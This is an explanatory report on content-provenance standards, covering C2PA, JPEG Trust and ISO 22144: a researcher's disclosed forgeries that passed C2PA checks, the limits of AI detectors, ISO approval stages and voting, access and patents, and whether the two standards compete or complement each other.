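In *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (25 August 2026), security researcher Buchanan published an AI-generated image that passed C2PA validation as an unedited photograph from the Pixel Camera app. Buchanan also uploaded a video that YouTube wrongly labelled as captured with a camera. Buchanan had taken control of a phone and made it sign files that hadn't come from its image sensor. The app had C2PA's highest security rating, and Buchanan argues that its makers can't realistically fix the weakness in phones already sold.

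Buchanan had reported the problems to the companies concerned at least 90 days earlier. The only response the article describes is that Google appears to have removed the YouTube label on the day of publication. Buchanan records no reply from C2PA.

A profile that relies on C2PA's checks would have passed this image, because the signature and certificate were genuine. A newsroom could change its profile to reject photographs from the affected phone models without waiting for C2PA to act. But this would also reject photographs from honest users of those models, because the newsroom couldn't single out the compromised phone. Lynch and Hanna explain that Google manages its certificates so that nobody can link a photograph to its maker or to other photographs from the same phone.

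It could instead add a rule based on an AI detector, but false alarms would be a problem. Full Fact (2026) found that Google's detector had flagged five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google updated the tool after the investigation. Even a fairly accurate detector gives mostly false alarms when forgeries are rare. Suppose that one in 1,000 signed photographs is forged, and that a detector catches 90% of forgeries and wrongly flags 2% of genuine photographs. The share of flagged photographs that are really forged is then

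$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.9}{0.001 \times 0.9 + 0.999 \times 0.02} \approx 4\%$$

A rule like this could help an editor choose which pictures to examine, but it would be a poor basis for rejecting them automatically.

A profile would have been more useful against Buchanan's next demonstration. *How to Hack Time, With C2PA* (2 October 2026) shows a photograph of a lottery ticket with the winning numbers for a draw on 28 August. The photograph had a valid time-stamp from hours before the draw, but Buchanan had edited the numbers in afterwards. The time-stamp service had worked correctly, but the hard binding was weak because C2PA gives signers wide freedom to leave parts of a file out of the hash. Buchanan credits another critic, Neal Krawetz, with pointing this out in June 2025. Buchanan found no checking tool that flagged the altered picture as unusual.

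JPEG Trust's indicator set lists the gaps in the hash, so a profile can test them. The profile could reject any file whose gaps are much larger than its record, but only if the extraction program also supplies the record's size, for which the draft has no standard field. Even a small gap can be dangerous in the wrong place, so Buchanan wants C2PA to specify which parts of each file format a signer may leave out of the hash, and to require validators to enforce those limits.

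## Two routes through ISO and the question of rivalry, 2024 to 2026

In their next version, C2PA's members could adopt the limits Buchanan wants. The JPEG Committee would have to put the same change to a vote of national standards bodies, which takes months. C2PA's text entered ISO's procedure in October 2024 and is still going through it, so statements that C2PA is already an ISO standard are wrong.

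### Who approves each text

An ISO text passes through numbered stages. Experts in a working group write a committee draft (CD, stage 30), and the committee's national members comment on it. National standards bodies, one per country, then vote on the next version, the Draft International Standard (DIS, stage 40). The final text is approved in stage 50, sometimes after a second vote on a Final Draft International Standard (FDIS), and published in stage 60.

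Under ISO's rules, a DIS needs two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it. Abstentions don't count, and neither do objections without a technical reason. With $Y_P$ and $N_P$ for the participating members' votes for and against, and $Y$ and $N$ for those of all countries, the conditions are

$$\frac{Y_P}{Y_P + N_P} \ge \frac{2}{3} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{N}{Y + N} \le \frac{1}{4}$$

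The second condition lets a minority block a draft. C2PA's text went to ISO/TC 171/SC 2, the committee for document formats such as PDF, which has 22 participating members according to ISO. If only those 22 voted, six votes against would defeat a draft that 16 countries supported.

Each country prepares its own ISO vote. Germany's standards body, DIN, assigns JPEG Trust to its multimedia committee (DIN, *ISO/IEC PRF 21617-1*, 2025) and Content Credentials to a committee for records management and archiving (DIN, *Authenticity of information*, 2025). Two German committees therefore review much the same data structure.

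C2PA has no national votes. Its members, mostly technology and media companies, write and adopt the specification themselves, which is much faster. Work on JPEG Trust's second edition began on 28 January 2025, according to DIN. Voting on the DIS closed on 30 December, according to *ISO/IEC DIS 21617-1* from ISS, the Serbian standards institute, and the edition came out 19 months after work began. In that time C2PA released versions 2.2 and 2.3, and C2PA's chair was already presenting the new features of 2.4 in May 2026, according to the PDF Association's *Cheers from London!* (2026).

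### Access, patents and influence

Anyone can read C2PA's specification online for free. The Slovak retailer Normservis sells the 73-page second edition of JPEG Trust Part 1 for €260.70 before tax (*ISO/IEC 21617-1-ed.2.0*, 2026). Commenting on a draft can also cost money. DIN ran a public enquiry on Part 2 until 7 July 2026 and sold the text from €76.70 (*ISO/IEC DIS 21617-2*, 2026).

The JPEG Committee would like its specifications to be free. Rosenthol (2025) told the group that maintains the PNG image format at W3C, the web standards body, that the Committee had been trying for some time without success. The price also affects which standards other groups can build on. The PNG group had just decided to ask for certain specifications to be made public so that it could cite them. Another member, Leo Barnes, replied that ISO generally agrees only if the text is also public elsewhere, typically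 because several standards bodies wrote it together.

JPEG has used that kind of partnership for JPEG XE, its format for event cameras. ITU-T will also publish JPEG XE as a Recommendation, and ITU-T Recommendations are normally free. A joint text with ITU-T might have made JPEG Trust free too, but Rosenthol warns that the choice has to be made when a standard is first created, so it would be hard to arrange now.

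ISO can include patented technology in a standard if the owner agrees to license it, either for free or for a reasonable fee. In the foreword to JPEG Trust's first edition, ISO (2025) reported that it had received notice of patents that implementers might need, but didn't name them. In the foreword to the draft second edition, ISO (2025) reported no such notice. The patents may have concerned material that the Committee later removed, or the editors may have used ISO's standard wording for a draft. C2PA's parent, the Joint Development Foundation, lets each project choose its patent terms, including royalty-free ones, and members accept those terms when they join. Neither ISO's rules nor the Foundation's bind patent owners who don't participate.

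C2PA is more open to outside groups than its corporate membership suggests. The human rights organisation WITNESS joined at the start, helped write its guiding principles and co-chairs its task force on threats and harms. Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory (2025), in *Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards*, describe a WITNESS-led assessment that identified 38 potential harms, with consultations in Nairobi, Bogotá, São Paulo and Bangkok. But they write that it is too early to tell whether C2PA will put the recommended safeguards ahead of commercial pressure. They also want an independent body that could recommend revoking the certificates of harmful products, because they don't think an industry-led organisation should be solely responsible for oversight.

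At ISO, a group like WITNESS has to work through a national standards body or a liaison organisation, and a liaison has no vote. The early discussion is easier to join because JPEG's working party on JPEG Trust has a public mailing list. In April 2026, JPEG published the dates of the working party's next online meetings and instructions for subscribing to the list (JPEG, 2026).

### The four parts of JPEG Trust

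The last detailed public account of Parts 2 to 4 is from the Committee's meeting in July 2026:

| Part | Committee draft | DIS | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Core foundation, second edition | – | Voting closed December 2025 | Published August 2026 |
| 2: Trust profiles and reports | October 2025 | April 2026 | Promoted to FDIS in July 2026 |
| 3: Media asset watermarking | January 2026 | April 2026 | DIS |
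| 4: Reference software | October 2025 | April 2026 | DIS |

JPEG's own announcements conflict on when the second edition of Part 1 was published. After its April meeting, JPEG (2026) stated that the edition had been published "recently". But Pinheiro, the Committee's communication chair, reports from the July meeting in *About Antonio Pinheiro*, a page of his columns, that it was complete but not yet published. Normservis gives the issue date as 26 August 2026, which fits the July account. Another retailer's page, technickenormy.cz's *ISO/IEC 21617-1* (2025), marks the first edition as no longer valid.

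Of the remaining parts, Part 2 is closest to publication. It is at the FDIS stage, where countries can only accept or reject a text, so its rules for profiles and reports are unlikely to change much. Part 3 covers invisible watermarks, and JPEG (2026) lists labelling AI-generated media, managing digital rights and tracing a file's source as uses. The Committee scheduled its next meeting for 19 to 23 October in Hangzhou (JPEG, 2026). It has not yet published the results, but it took seven weeks or more to report on its January and April meetings.

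### C2PA's text at ISO

ISO calls C2PA's text ISO 22144, *Authenticity of Information – Content Credentials*. DIN dates the project to 28 October 2024, and the 165-page Draft International Standard (DIS) followed in January 2025. The project moved so quickly because it used ISO's fast track, which lets a finished text from outside go directly to the DIS vote. ASIS&T's *ISO/DIS 22144, Authenticity of Information* explains that a positive vote would have sent the document to publication.

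That hasn't happened, and public records disagree on where the project stands. The PDF Association, which helps run the committee and so should know, lists it as a DIS "On Hold" in *Current ISO work related to PDF*, updated on 28 October 2026. DIN lists it as a committee draft, one stage earlier, although an older version of the same page, *Authenticity of Information* (2025), lists it as a DIS. Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory's June 2025 paper cites ISO's page for a committee draft, so ISO had changed the label by then.

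Going back a stage could mean that the DIS failed its vote or that the committee decided to rework the text. Neither the ballot result nor the reason for the hold is public.

The one known vote against the draft came from ASIS&T, a professional society for information science, which received it through another ISO committee. ASIS&T had no problem with the technical details but objected to outdated references, particularly an old version of Dublin Core, a common set of metadata fields. Its vote is poor evidence of why the project stopped, because ASIS&T isn't a national member of ISO and editors could quickly fix the references.

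The JPEG Committee may have expected ISO 22144 to be ready in time for the second edition of JPEG Trust. The change history in ISO's August 2025 draft describes JPEG Trust as aligned with the "C2PA Technical Specification (Content Credentials)", which it calls equivalent to version 2.1 of the C2PA specification. This equates the specification with itself. The sentence would make sense if it originally named ISO 22144 and an editor replaced the name when that project stalled. If so, the ISO 22144 text on hold is essentially C2PA 2.1, and publishing it unchanged would give ISO a version that C2PA has since replaced three times.

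The hold also affects ISO 32008, which covers Content Credentials in PDF files. Its scope refers to the format "as formalized in ISO 22144", according to ISS's *ISO/CD 32008*. The committee's two consultations on ISO 32008 closed in August 2025 and on 9 July 2026. If ISO 22144 remains on hold, the editors may have to cite C2PA's specification directly.

JPEG Trust's draft second edition already cites C2PA 2.1 in that way. Unless the editors changed this before publication, an ISO standard now makes parts of C2PA's specification binding. A company can truthfully advertise that its product follows an ISO standard that uses C2PA's format, but it can't call C2PA an ISO standard, because the specification itself has no ISO status.

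### Liaisons and shared people

C2PA is a Category A liaison of TC 171/SC 2, so it can see the committee's documents, attend meetings and send experts, but it cannot vote. ISO's rules also let such liaisons propose texts for the fast track. IPTC (the news industry's standards body), ITU and the PDF Association have the same status.

Contact between the two ISO committees is less balanced. TC 171/SC 2 can read the documents of SC 29, the JPEG Committee's parent, but ISO doesn't list SC 29 among the committees that can read TC 171/SC 2's documents. JPEG's experts would have to learn about changes to ISO 22144 from national bodies or colleagues. Whether C2PA has a formal liaison with SC 29 is unclear.

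Much of the coordination seems to depend on a few people, several of whom work for Adobe. Rosenthol, of Adobe, was on the organising committee of the first JPEG Trust Summit, planned for 12 and 13 November 2026 in London. In May Rosenthol also presented a technical proposal at the PDF Association's London meetings, held alongside those of TC 171/SC 2. Adobe provided most of the meeting space. The summit's programme (JPEG, 2026) also lists John Collomosse, of Adobe and the University of Surrey, and Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director. These connections make accidental contradictions less likely.

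### Complement or competitor

JPEG presents JPEG Trust as an addition to what the industry already uses, and its overview describes the framework as compatible with "other widely adopted industry standards". ISO's draft justifies the added layer of evaluation by stating that "no single trust model" can suit everyone. The clearest sign of cooperation from C2PA is that its specification requires programs to read Trust Declarations.

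Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory also see cooperation. They cite JPEG Trust and ISO 22144 as evidence that C2PA's specification could become "the default approach to content authenticity at scale". In this view, JPEG's standard spreads C2PA's design instead of competing with it. WITNESS works inside C2PA, so this isn't a fully independent opinion, but a camera maker's situation supports it. A phone that writes ordinary Content Credentials already produces files that JPEG Trust software can evaluate, so its maker doesn't have to choose between two formats.

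ISO status also gives JPEG Trust a standing with governments that C2PA can't provide on its own. World Trade Organization rules encourage governments to base technical regulations on international standards, and a country that distrusts an industry consortium still has a vote at ISO. In April the Committee asked its JPEG Trust group to find ways to align with China's standard for labelling AI-generated content. The summit programme included policy speakers from the Finnish government, the US Library of Congress and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology.

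JPEG Trust and C2PA are most plausibly rivals in the tools built around their shared format. JPEG Trust's watermarking part is meant to connect a file with its metadata, as soft bindings do in C2PA. JPEG Trust's reference software will exist alongside C2PA's open-source library, and C2PA's crJSON format overlaps with JPEG Trust's trust indicator set. If C2PA defined its own profiles, it would compete with the most distinctive part of JPEG Trust.

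Some of this duplication could be useful. A watermarking method from Part 3 could point to a C2PA manifest, and a second implementation can expose errors in the first. Two vocabularies and two sets of field names have no such benefit and create extra work for developers. If ISO also publishes 22144, developers could have to deal with C2PA's current version, an ISO copy of an older version, and a JPEG standard that cites the older version directly.

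The Committee evidently considers the relationship with C2PA unfinished. In the same April mandate, it told the JPEG Trust group to discuss alignment with C2PA, suggest how to proceed and draft a white paper on the subject. The Committee had begun to build on C2PA's structure more than three years earlier.

Adoption is very uneven. Google's phones and messaging app already use Content Credentials, and YouTube displays labels based on them. JPEG Trust's summit programme still listed a "first deployment" 22 months after the first edition appeared. The speakers were Deepayan Bhowmik of Newcastle University, which had answered the Committee's call for proposals, and Philippe Rixhon, a co-chair of the JPEG Trust group. The group's chair, Frederik Temmermans, was due to show a second deployment. The programme doesn't name either deployment or its users, so they could be anything from a working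 service to a research trial.

There is no clear public sign yet of a commercial product that advertises JPEG Trust support, or of a newsroom, platform or government publishing a profile for its own use. The summit programme does list speakers from potential users such as the Belgian news agency Belga, Airbus and the photo agencies' association CEPIC, as well as one from AMAS, an ITU-hosted collaboration on authenticity standards. A talk is weak evidence of adoption, though, and none of these organisations has to replace Content Credentials to try JPEG Trust.

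According to Pinheiro, the Committee is considering restructuring the whole family of standards to separate the core trust framework from provenance, rights, watermarking and detection. That could reduce the overlap considerably, because the provenance part could become little more than a reference to C2PA's specification, or to ISO 22144 if it is ever published. The Committee could then update that reference without revising the rules for profiles and reports.
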